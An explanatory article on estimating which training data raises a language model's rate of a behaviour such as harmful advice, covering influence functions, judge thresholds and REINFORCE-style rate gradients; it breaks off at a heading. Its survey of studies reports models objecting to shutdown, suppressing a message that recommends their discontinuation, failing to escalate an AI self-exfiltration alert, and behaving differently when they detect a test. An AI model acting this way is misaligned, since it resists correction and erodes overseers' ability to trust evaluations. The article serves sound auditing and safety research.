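# Attributing a language model's behavioral propensities to its training data

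## What does it mean to attribute a propensity to training data?

Training data attribution means estimating how a machine-learning model's behavior would change if its developers removed, added or reweighted some of its training data. Most methods take one output of a language model, such as a sentence, and score each training example by how much it raised or lowered the probability of that output. A propensity, by contrast, is the rate at which a model does something, such as flattering its users, deceiving them or giving unsafe advice, across many prompts and sampled answers. Attributing a propensity means finding the training data that raises or lowers that rate.

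An auditor might test a fine-tuned model and find harmful advice in 45 of 100 answers. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training that adapts an already trained model using a smaller, more specific dataset. The auditor has this dataset and wants to know which parts of it caused the harmful advice. The 45% rate is realistic, since *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of about 45% after fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice.

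Finding the examples that produced one particular harmful answer may be interesting, but it does not show the auditor how to lower the 45. Suppose that on some prompt the model gives harmful answer A with probability 20%, harmful answer B with probability 20%, and a harmless answer otherwise. The auditor traces A to a batch of examples, deletes the batch and retrains. The probability of A falls to 10%, but the probability of B rises to 30%. The explanation of A was correct, yet the model still gives a harmful answer to this prompt 40% of the time.

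Training data can also make a model more likely to use a phrase without giving it the disposition that the phrase expresses, and a query about one text cannot separate the two effects. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) traced an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared short strings such as "continue existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages did share a theme, roughly the wish to go on living.

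Every training example here is bad career advice, yet most of the 44 test prompts concern other things, such as a pan of burning oil, scuba diving without training, or what the model would do as ruler of the world. Researchers call this pattern emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds the condition that the harmful content must lie outside the fine-tuning domain, so a model that gives bad career advice in response to a cooking question would not qualify. An auditor might try to prevent the behavior by reading the data and removing the worst examples, but this may not work because how bad an example looks is a weak guide to its effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the source of the bad-advice datasets, found that subtly wrong advice produced slightly more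 misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

### The definition

Let $b(x,y)$ equal 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ shows the behavior, and 0 if it does not. In practice the label comes from a judge, a second language model or a classifier that reads the answer. Paulo and colleagues had a judge score each answer from 0 to 9 and counted anything below 3 as misaligned. The propensity that a training dataset $D$ gives rise to is then a triple average:

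$$P(D)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim T(D)}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,b(x,y)\,\big]$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out. A model with parameters $\theta$ assigns probabilities $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to the possible answers to a prompt, and the innermost average runs over answers drawn from those probabilities. The middle one runs over prompts from a stated set $Q$. The outermost runs over $T(D)$, the range of models that training on $D$ can produce. The attribution of a subset $S$ of the data is the difference that its removal makes:

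$$A(S)=P(D)-P(D\setminus S)$$

A positive $A(S)$ means $S$ raised the rate. If the model gives harmful advice 45% of the time with $S$ in the data and 40% without it, $A(S)$ is 5 percentage points.

This definition is a special case of a more general one. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines influence as the expected change in a behavior under an intervention on the data and a training process that turns the altered data into a model. Influence is well defined only when all three are specified. Here the behavior is a rate, the intervention is removal, and the process is retraining from the same starting point. The paper tests how much these choices matter on a logistic regression trained on pictures of clothing, which is simple enough to compute influence exactly. Even without approximation error, changing any one of the behavior measure, the intervention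 or the training process could change how the examples ranked.

The older question about single outputs is the narrowest case of this definition. If $Q$ contains only one prompt, and $b$ equals 1 for one exact text and 0 for every other, then $P$ is the probability of that text. The rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts the judge would label harmful, weighted by how often each prompt occurs. There are too many such texts to list, so a method has to work from a sample.

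The definition also applies when $D$ contains preference data rather than answers for the model to imitate. Each example is then a prompt with two answers, one of which a person or another model preferred, and $S$ is a set of these examples. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a widely used method that trains the model on such examples with a simple classification loss, without first fitting a separate model of human preferences.

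### Where the randomness comes from

A language model computes probabilities for the next word fragment, and a program samples from them, so the same prompt can produce dangerous advice one time and sound advice the next. Evaluators therefore sample several answers to each prompt to estimate how often a behavior occurs. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice answered each of 168 prompts eight times, and 360 of the 1,344 answers (26.8%) counted as misaligned.

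Prompts also vary, but the evaluator influences this variation by choosing $Q$. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad yet uneven across evaluation questions. Paulo and colleagues also found that their models gave misaligned answers more often to questions about safety and harm, which tend to ask for advice, than to questions about the model's persona or worldview. Adding more safety questions to the test would therefore raise the 45 without any change to the model. The data responsible for the rate on one set of prompts may also not be the data responsible for the rate on another.

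Two training runs on identical data differ in their random initialization and in the order of the examples, and evaluators call this combination the seed. In fine-tuning, most of the weights start from the same pretrained model, but developers often train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, which starts out partly random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose treating each run as one draw from a distribution over models. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that noise from the seed is often larger than the attribution values of single examples. On two small image datasets, changing the initialization caused more of this noise than reshuffling the batches did. Paulo and colleagues therefore trained twelve models for every filtered dataset, combining four initializations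 with three data orders.

An auditor who wants to measure the rate in a single model can drop the outermost average, which is over training runs. For attribution, the average can't easily be dropped, if at all, because the auditor has to compare that model with one from another training run. If the second model's rate is 3 points lower only because of its seed, the auditor will wrongly attribute the difference to $S$.

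### Retraining as the reference answer

The most direct way to find $A(S)$ is to delete $S$, retrain with several seeds, and take the difference between the rates with and without $S$. Every method that uses less compute estimates the result of this experiment or a similar one.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with a bonus reward for sampled answers that showed a planted association between two nonsense words. Because the association was planted, the answers that caused the behavior were known. Retraining without those answers lowered the measured behavior by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds, while retraining without an equal number of randomly chosen other answers changed it by 0.00 every time. The random control matters as much as the main result because deleting any data also shortens or dilutes training. The effect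 varied more than twofold across seeds. On the first seed, the behavior stayed at about 0.65 even after the removal, because a short warm-up before the reinforcement learning had already taught the association. Removing a set of data therefore measures what it adds given everything else the model has learned.

An auditor, unlike an experimenter who planted the cause, doesn't know which set of examples to remove. Testing the 5,900 bad-advice examples one by one, with twelve seeds each, would take 70,800 fine-tuning runs, and most of the individual effects would be too small to distinguish from noise. Even accurate individual effects wouldn't show what removing a group does. When Paulo and colleagues removed a random fifth of the data, the rate of misaligned answers hardly changed, presumably because the model learns much the same thing from the remaining examples. The model trained without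 any of the data gives misaligned answers less than 5% of the time. If the examples contributed separately and additively, removing a fifth of them should on average have lowered the rate by a fifth of the gap between the full-data model and that one, or about 8 points.

Sometimes the auditor cannot retrain the model. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, distinguish cases by whether the investigator has access to the training algorithm, the checkpoints saved during training, or only the finished model. An investigator with the training algorithm can ask how much an example contributed to the model. When only the finished model is available, Wei and colleagues instead ask how sensitive the model is to the example. They train the model a little further on the full data, do the same without the example, and average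 the difference over random data orders. The investigator can run this counterfactual too, but it measures the effect of further training and may give a different answer from retraining.

### The influence function

An influence function is a formula that estimates, without retraining, the effect of slightly reweighting a training example. Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss over $N$ examples. Now add a little extra weight $\epsilon$ to the loss on one example $z$. The old parameters no longer sit at the minimum, since the extra term pushes them along $-\epsilon\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$, and they move until the pull from the rest of the data balances the push. How far they move depends on the curvature of the total loss, which the Hessian $H$, the matrix of its second derivatives, describes. The shift is $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$. To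 see what it does to a quantity of interest $f$, the query, multiply by the gradient of $f$:

$$I_f(z)=-\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

The query gradient is the direction in which a change of parameters would raise $f$ fastest. The example gradient gives the direction in which training on $z$ pushes. Between them stands the inverse Hessian, which accounts for what Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, call the resistance of the other training points: a push in a direction the other data cares little about moves the model a long way. Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon=-1/N$, so the formula predicts that $f$ will change by $-I_f(z)/N$. If $f$ is the propensity, adding up over a subset gives an estimate of the attribution,

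$$A(S)\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z\in S}I_f(z),$$

with the catch that adding up assumes away exactly the redundancy that showed in the bad-advice data. A further difficulty is that a judge's verdict of 0 or 1 has no gradient. Something differentiable has to stand in for it as $f$, and the choice of stand-in affects which examples come out on top.

The idea comes from robust statistics, where Frank Hampel used it in 1974 to study how estimates respond to small changes in the data. Koh and Liang brought it into modern machine learning. For a logistic regression that recognizes handwritten digits, their predictions of the effect of removing a training point closely matched the results of removing it and retraining. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, when the largest before then had about 300 million. They used pretrained models, and each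 query was still a single response. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a summary of that research for general readers, names fine-tuning as the next step and says that any fine-tuning objective could have surprising consequences.

The main obstacle was the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, which makes it too large to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang used an iterative procedure that avoids storing the matrix, but it can take thousands of steps for a single query. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats the layers as independent, builds each layer's block of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, and then corrects the scale along each of the resulting directions. They found it about as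 accurate as the iterative method and orders of magnitude faster.

Gradient similarity is a substitute that takes less compute because it leaves out the Hessian. It scores an example by the dot product of its gradient with the query gradient, or by the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores their lengths. Li and colleagues show that, to first order, the dot product gives the effect that one more training step on the example would have on the query, which is different from the influence function it is usually said to approximate. In their logistic regression, the one-step ranking and the ranking from the inverse Hessian were nearly uncorrelated. However, Paulo and colleagues found that the cosine and EK-FAC selected largely the same bad advice for removal. Perhaps the difference mattered little there because fine-tuning a small adapter for one pass over the data is close enough to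 taking a few steps. Wei and colleagues offer some support for this. In their tests, first-order scores predicted the effect of a short period of further training well, sometimes better than influence functions did at any point, but the predictions got worse as training continued.

The influence function formula assumes that the parameters have a single best setting and that training reaches it, but neither assumption holds for neural networks. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions are a poor match for the counterfactual that motivated them. They better approximate how a model would respond if it could move only slightly from its current weights and outputs. Influence functions could therefore completely miss a behavior that arises because training reorganizes the network.

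### Scoring the predictions

To measure how well an attribution method predicts the results of retraining, researchers mostly use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced. They train a model on each of many random subsets of the training data. For each subset, the prediction is the sum of the method's scores for the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' actual outputs, so 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no correlation. According to Park and colleagues, computing it requires 100 to 500 models.

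Scores vary widely between methods. In *Bergson*, the paper on an open-source attribution library of the same name, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times. EK-FAC had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.26. A method called MAGIC, which differentiates through every step of the training run instead of relying on the finished model, scored 0.98, but it has to run the training itself, so an auditor who receives only the final weights can't use it. An LDS of 0.26 is probably less of a problem than it looks for an auditor who wants to lower the rate of a behavior, because random subsets resemble one another and are hard to rank, whereas the auditor needs only to find the examples with the most extreme effects. The queries in that test were losses on single passages, so it didn't measure how well a method ranks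 subsets by their effect on a propensity. That measurement would have additional noise from the judge's errors and the sampling of answers.

### What to compare

$A(S)$ is a difference between two mean rates, which is the natural quantity for the auditor in the example. One could also compare the whole distribution of the rate over training runs before and after removing data. A dataset that yields 45% on every seed has the same $P(D)$ as one that yields 5% on half the seeds and 85% on the other half, but a developer about to train once would want to know which dataset they have. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define the influence of data on such a distribution rather than on its mean.

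One could also drop the label and measure a distance between the distributions of answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* gives a reason to do this. Two models with the same misalignment rate can be misaligned in entirely different ways, and removing $S$ might turn one into the other while $A(S)$ stays at zero. A distance would detect this change, but it would also detect changes in tone or length. Because a distance has no sign, the auditor would still need the judge to find out whether the answers had become more or less harmful.

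## How is a model's propensity measured?

To measure a propensity, evaluators choose a set of prompts, sample the model's answers, have a judge score each one, and report the share that score below some threshold. Most research on emergent misalignment follows a procedure that Jan Betley and colleagues introduced in 2025, when they discovered the phenomenon. As *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes it, a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and again for alignment with human values. The evaluators discard refusals, stray computer code and answers with a coherence score below 50. They count the remaining answers with an alignment score below 30 as misaligned, and report them as a share of all remaining answers.

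Because refusals are excluded from the denominator, a change in their number alone can change the rate. Suppose a model gives 20 misaligned answers, 60 harmless ones and 20 refusals. Its rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. If a change in the training data turns another 20 harmless answers into refusals, the rate rises to 33%, although the model gives no more misaligned answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that keeps refusals in the denominator for dangerous content, where refusing is the right response. For hallucination, EMERGE excludes them because a refusal leaves nothing to check against the facts.

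### How the attribution inherits these choices

Suppose an auditor compares a model trained on all the data with one trained without a subset $S$. Each model gives 100 answers to requests for advice and 100 answers to questions about its opinions. In this invented example, the judge's alignment scores come out as follows:

| Prompts | Training data | Below 30 | 30 to 49 | 50 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
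| Advice | All | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Advice | Without $S$ | 30 | 28 | 42 |
| Opinions | All | 10 | 15 | 75 |
| Opinions | Without $S$ | 10 | 15 | 75 |

The auditor still has to pick a threshold and decide how much weight each kind of prompt gets. The attribution $A(S)$ depends on both:

| Share of advice prompts | Counts as misaligned | Rate, all data | Rate without $S$ | $A(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
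| 50% | Below 30 | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| 50% | Below 50 | 42.5% | 41.5% | 1 point |
| 80% | Below 30 | 42% | 26% | 16 points |
| 20% | Below 30 | 18% | 14% | 4 points |

None of these four attributions is a mistake. $S$ mostly made bad advice worse, without making it much more common. With a threshold of 30, this change in severity shows up as a change in frequency, and with a threshold of 50 it hardly shows up at all. An auditor who cares about severity should therefore look at the distribution of scores as well as the rate. An attribution method that predicts the 10 points perfectly would also look badly wrong if someone tested it against the rate at the other threshold.

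### Judges and thresholds

Real scores are at least as sensitive as the invented ones. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored answers that models had already given, so the models' behavior was the same in every measurement. For a model fine-tuned on a legal dataset, the misalignment rate was 26.87% if a score of exactly 30 counted as aligned and 42.00% if it counted as misaligned, because about 15% of the answers scored exactly 30. On answers from another model, replacing the judge GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini raised the rate from 3.72% to 8.02% at the same threshold.

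Evaluators can fix the boundary problem by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, instead of taking the judge's single most likely score. The average almost never lands exactly on 30, and the legal model's rate with this method was 32.71% under either rule. Averaging does not reduce disagreement between judges.

Gupta and colleagues also object to the wording of the judge's instructions. The standard prompt tells the judge that the evaluator is worried the model "might be harmful for humans", which could lower scores. This effect is plausible, but its size is unknown because their re-scoring varied the threshold, the judge and the averaging, not the wording.

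One reply is that attribution needs only differences between rates, and a constant bias partly cancels in a difference. If a judge wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of harmless answers and misses a fraction $m$ of harmful ones, then a true rate $P$ comes out as

$$P_{\text{measured}}=f+(1-f-m)\,P, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A_{\text{measured}}(S)=(1-f-m)\,A(S).$$

With $f=5\%$ and $m=15\%$, every attribution shrinks by a fifth, but the ranking of subsets stays the same. This holds only if the judge makes the same errors on both models. If removing $S$ also changes the tone of the answers, and the judge reacts to tone, the errors no longer cancel. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests models acting as agents, the judge agreed well with a human expert on 105 responses (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but it often misread neutral phrases as malicious.

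Some direct evidence also suggests that comparisons hold up when the threshold changes. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) moved the threshold from 50 to 90. The rates changed, but the pattern of before-and-after differences from fine-tuning held across three tasks and four models. This is reassuring about the direction of a large effect, but less so for an auditor ranking many small subsets, because a different threshold could easily change their order.

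Fine-tuning can also raise the measured rate when nothing in the data is harmful. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 harmless statements of unpopular aesthetic taste, and 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned. Another group had reported 4.0% after training on explicitly misaligned code. EMERGE addresses this by pairing 12 of its 13 harmful datasets with a matched control, a model trained on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misaligned behavior, perhaps because ordinary good answers are closer than odd tastes to what the model had already learned. EMERGE also measures a separate rate for each of eight behaviors, over 3,202 test items, instead of a single overall rate. It has only one training run for each model and dataset, so some of the differences between its profiles may come from the random seed.

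### Rates that depend on context

A model can show a behavior almost never on one set of questions and often on the same questions in a different format. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the eight questions that Betley's group had used, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. They then added a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the user's question, telling the model to format its answer as a Python string. The rate rose to 22.3% for the mixture with 20% insecure code and to 25.0% for the one with 90%.

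An auditor who used only the standard questions would conclude that the insecure code had almost no effect. Averaging over the formatted questions also hides differences between them. On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell, so the same kind of data can raise the overall rate while lowering the rate on a particular question.

Auditors can't test every context, but they can use the training data to choose which ones to test. In a second experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. None of the model's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Test prompts that share surface features with the suspect data are therefore worth including, with the rate of misaligned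 answers to them reported separately.

### Measuring what changes the rate

In *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) investigated what makes models misbehave more or less often. They built 11 environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model can act against people's wishes. In one, an assistant sorts Slack messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a model working as a security analyst can fail to escalate an alert about an AI copying itself out of the company's systems. The researchers call such acts "unsanctioned" because confusion or caution might explain some of them. Their judges checked for one concrete act per environment, such as suppressing a particular message, which is easier than judging whether an answer is aligned with human values.

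In these environments they varied 12 factors independently. They call six of them strategic, because these should matter to an agent pursuing its own ends:

- whether the model has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want
- whether the model faces replacement or restriction
- whether people will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned act would succeed
- whether its written reasoning is private

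The non-strategic factors were instructions to avoid misalignment, to act independently or to reason in a certain way, plus the amount of irrelevant content, the date, and the name of the tag around the model's reasoning. The researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted a Bayesian generalized linear model, in this case a logistic regression. If $p$ is the probability of an unsanctioned act by model $M$ in environment $E$, then

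$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b_{M,E}+c_1(F_1)+\dots+c_{12}(F_{12}).$$

The intercept $b_{M,E}$ accounts for how often that model generally misbehaves in that environment. Each $c_i$ is the shift from factor $F_i$. "Bayesian" means that every coefficient starts with a broad range of plausible values, which the data then narrows, so each estimate comes with its uncertainty.

#### What an effect size adds

The coefficients can be converted to odds ratios. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and an odds ratio of 2 means that a factor doubles them. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer this scale because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are 4 percentage points. Similarly, removing one subset of training data might lower a rate from 45% to 40%, while removing another might lower it from 6% to 1%. Both subsets have an attribution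 of 5 percentage points, but the odds fall by a factor of 1.2 in the first case and 6.3 in the second. Odds are better for measuring how strongly data affects a disposition, while percentage points are better for estimating how many users will get harmful advice.

The separate intercepts also matter. GPT-5 acted in an unsanctioned way in 678 of 7,557 samples (9%), and all 678 came from one environment, in which the model had to compile a review and failed to flag an incorrect automated decision. The researchers think confusion may explain some of these cases. GPT-5 had no cases in the 5,309 samples from the other ten environments, so the 9% depends almost entirely on how often the researchers sampled that one environment.

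The study varied the models' inputs but not their training. An auditor could add a term to the same regression for whether $S$ was in the training data. That term's coefficient would be an attribution on the odds scale, and an interaction term would estimate how much $S$ matters in different contexts.

#### Guarding against circular analysis

The researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behavior in their first versions of the environments, and they had to rewrite them until some appeared. This can make later comparisons misleading. Suppose someone keeps editing a scenario in which the model is under threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehavior. The drop may have had nothing to do with the threat, because the scenario was selected for being extreme and almost any change to it would bring the rate back toward normal.

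To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their edits on randomly drawn combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, and they registered their main analyses in advance. An auditor can make the same mistake by picking the prompts on which the original model did worst and then measuring improvement against those same answers. Even retraining on identical data with a new seed would then appear to help. Drawing fresh samples from the original model doesn't fully prevent this, because some of the prompts may have been bad only for that seed. Choosing the prompts before looking at the rates is safer.

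#### Findings

Stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions against misalignment and instructions about independence had the largest effects. Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of what the 12 factors explained together, and for 30% to 70% in most of the 17 models with enough data. This share did not clearly rise or fall with capability. Whether the act would succeed made little difference, which the researchers read as some evidence that consequences do not strongly drive models.

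More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, but much of this effect came from one environment, in which a user asks for an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models often asked for clarification before sending it. When the researchers excluded the four most ambiguous environments, the effect in the more capable half of the models shrank greatly. They also warn that results from environments built to elicit misbehavior may be weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. The guards against circular analysis make the comparisons between factors more trustworthy, but don't address this limitation.

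Another alternative to the raw rate comes from psychological testing. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats a propensity as a hidden quantity and assumes that a model is likely to succeed at a task only if this quantity lies within a certain interval. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides scoring rubrics and annotated test items for placing a model's propensity on a scale from −3 to +3. This approach suits traits such as risk aversion, which a model can have too much or too little of. A rate seems adequate for harmful advice, where less is always better.

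### Behavior performed for researchers

A model may also behave differently because the prompt looks like a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that some apparent scheming is sycophancy, with the model producing the interesting misbehavior that safety researchers seem to want. Even when told they were in deployment, models classified 15% to 55% of interactions as evaluations. Baek and colleagues argue that a model that hides its misbehavior from evaluators should behave well whenever it detects a test, so misbehavior despite detecting one needs another explanation.

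Their other experiments are suggestive at best. Strengthening internal features related to sycophancy made one model about as sensitive to signs of evaluation as strengthening features related to scheming did. Fine-tuning on sycophantic answers significantly increased this sensitivity in three of four models. But both experiments measured whether models notice tests, and neither showed that a model misbehaves to please anyone. Baek and colleagues say that their results do not rule out scheming. They also describe contrary evidence from Anthropic, which found that suppressing activations related to evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased misbehavior. Recognizing a test could therefore make the measured rate of misbehavior too high or too low.

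The measured rate still describes how the model behaves on those prompts, whatever the motive. Gupta and colleagues similarly distinguish evidence of what a model does from evidence of why it does it, and they ask for interventions before anyone claims a cause. They argue that behavioral evidence is already enough to justify monitoring and further investigation, in response to the objection that demanding stronger evidence delays action on serious risks.

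Attribution can mislead if $S$ teaches the model to recognize tests, because removing $S$ would then change the measured rate more than it changes behavior in ordinary use. An auditor can check for this by estimating $A(S)$ twice, once on prompts that look like tests and once on prompts that look like real requests.

### Zeros and noise

Models' own reports of how often they misbehave are nearly useless as a measure of propensity, though they are easier to collect than behavioral measurements. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared self-reports with measured behavior for 12 model configurations on nine evaluations. When the models were given only a description of the situation, the correlation across conditions between their predictions and their actual rates averaged 0.04.

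Before making this comparison, Blandfort and Pawar checked which of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation had rates worth predicting. They dropped nine because the model did not show the behavior in any test condition. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, for example, took no harmful action in any of 24 scenarios involving blackmail, leaking or letting someone die, with 20 samples per scenario. If the rate is zero both with and without $S$, the attribution is also zero, and an auditor learns very little from it, because the model may lack the disposition, the prompts may fail to bring it out, or the model may have recognized the test. The behavior may also be rare, since a model with a true rate of 5% in a scenario would not show it in any of 20 samples about a third of the time. Harder prompts can raise a rate above zero, but they introduce the selection problems that Järviniemi and colleagues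 had to guard against.

Blandfort and Pawar dropped six more combinations because sampling error was too large relative to the differences between conditions. Five of these came from a discrimination test, which measures the difference between a model's rates of favorable decisions for one demographic group and a baseline group, with 50 samples per group. For rates near 50%, this difference has a standard error of about 10 points. The measured differences varied across conditions with a standard deviation of 11 to 19 points, so at 14 points about half of the variance would be noise. The researchers kept a combination only if simulated pairs of repeated measurements had a correlation of at least 0.5. An auditor ranking subsets of training data can run the same check on the estimates of $A(S)$, but the repeated measurements must then include new training runs as well as new answers.

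## How can a rate replace a single output in an influence calculation?

An influence function needs a query with a gradient. The rate of a behavior has one because it is the sum of the probabilities of the answers that a judge labels 1, and those probabilities change when the model's parameters move slightly. An auditor can therefore use the rate as the query. A single label has no gradient, because a given answer is still the same text and gets the same 0 or 1 after the parameters move.

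### The gradient of a rate

Let $r_\theta(x)$ be the rate on a single prompt $x$, meaning the total probability of all the answers the judge would flag:

$$r_\theta(x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,b(x,y)$$

Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the labels act as constants:

$$\nabla r_\theta(x)=\sum_y b(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

This sum runs over every possible text, which makes it useless as it stands. To turn it into an average over sampled answers, use the rule for differentiating a logarithm, $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, which means that $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Then

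$$\nabla r_\theta(x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,b(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,b(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

One more step makes the estimate less noisy. The probabilities of all answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to zero, and by the same substitution the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ is zero too. Subtracting a constant from every label on a prompt therefore leaves the average unchanged. The usual constant is the prompt's mean label, which is $r_\theta(x)$:

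$$\nabla r_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,(b(x,y)-r_\theta(x))\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Averaging this over the prompts in $Q$ gives the gradient of $p(\theta)$, the propensity of one trained model. Statisticians call $\nabla\log\pi$ the score function. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, the formula is called the policy gradient, and the standard way to estimate it from samples is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. *Uncovering Scaling Laws for Large Language Models via Inverse Problems* (2025) proposes using REINFORCE gradients to select fine-tuning data when the target metric, such as a judge's verdict, has no gradient.

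Everything in the formula is easy to compute. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its word fragments, and ordinary training code already computes its gradient. But that code often averages over the fragments instead of adding them up. Averaging divides each answer's weight by its length, so the result is no longer the gradient of the rate.

Putting $\nabla p$ into the influence function in place of $\nabla f$ gives

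$$I_p(z)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,(b(x,y)-r_\theta(x))\;I_{x,y}(z)\,\big],$$

where $I_{x,y}(z)=-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ is the influence of example $z$ on the log-probability of one answer. That is the classical sample-level calculation. The influence on a rate is a weighted average of many such influences, with positive weights for flagged answers and negative weights for the others, so the sample-level calculation is an ingredient of the distribution-level one.

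In the earlier example, the auditor deleted a batch of examples and saw the probability of harmful answer A fall by 10 points while that of harmful answer B rose by 10. A query about A alone gives this batch a high score. In the weighted average, A and B both have positive weights and their contributions cancel, so the batch scores about zero.

The auditor can add up the weighted gradients of all the answers into a single query gradient and multiply it by the inverse Hessian once, instead of computing a separate influence for each answer. To measure influence on the log-odds rather than in percentage points, the auditor can use the gradient $\nabla p/(p(1-p))$. This rescales every example's score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

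The formula describes a single trained model, so averaging over training runs means repeating the calculation for each one. Using a rate instead of a single output also does not fix the influence function's other weaknesses, such as the assumption that the effect of a group of training examples is the sum of their individual effects.

### Ten answers to one prompt

Suppose a model gives ten answers to a prompt and the judge flags three. The mean label is 0.3, so each flagged answer has a weight of $1-0.3=+0.7$ and each harmless one $0-0.3=-0.3$, and the weights add up to zero.

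The table shows three invented training examples and how much each one raises the log-probability of the answers per unit of extra training weight. The uncentered score uses the raw labels, 1 and 0, as weights.

| Training example | Effect on each flagged answer | Effect on each harmless answer | Uncentered score | Centered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches the usual format | +2 | +2 | 0.60 | 0 |
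| Gives bad advice | +1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Gives good advice | 0 | +1 | 0 | −0.21 |

Without centering, the format example looks twice as important as the bad advice. The format example makes all ten answers more likely, perhaps because they all begin the same way, but the uncentered score includes only the three harmful ones. Centering removes any effect that an example has equally on harmful and harmless answers. It also makes the good advice's score negative.

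The uncentered score is unbiased, but with only ten answers, sampling noise can easily dominate the ranking. No example can make every possible answer more likely, so the format example must have lowered the probability of other answers that weren't in this sample. A large enough sample would include them, and the format example's score would shrink toward zero.

Many attribution studies use the loss on a harmful answer as the query. If the model itself generated the harmful answers and the loss is summed over tokens, averaging this query over all of them gives exactly the uncentered ranking. This method estimates the right quantity, but with more noise than necessary. The equivalence fails if someone else wrote the harmful answers, because the model might almost never produce them.

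Centering doesn't remove features that correlate with harm. If the harmful answers tend to be short, a training example that teaches brevity gets a positive score. That score is correct to first order, because making short answers more common would raise the rate of harmful answers.

### Rare behaviors

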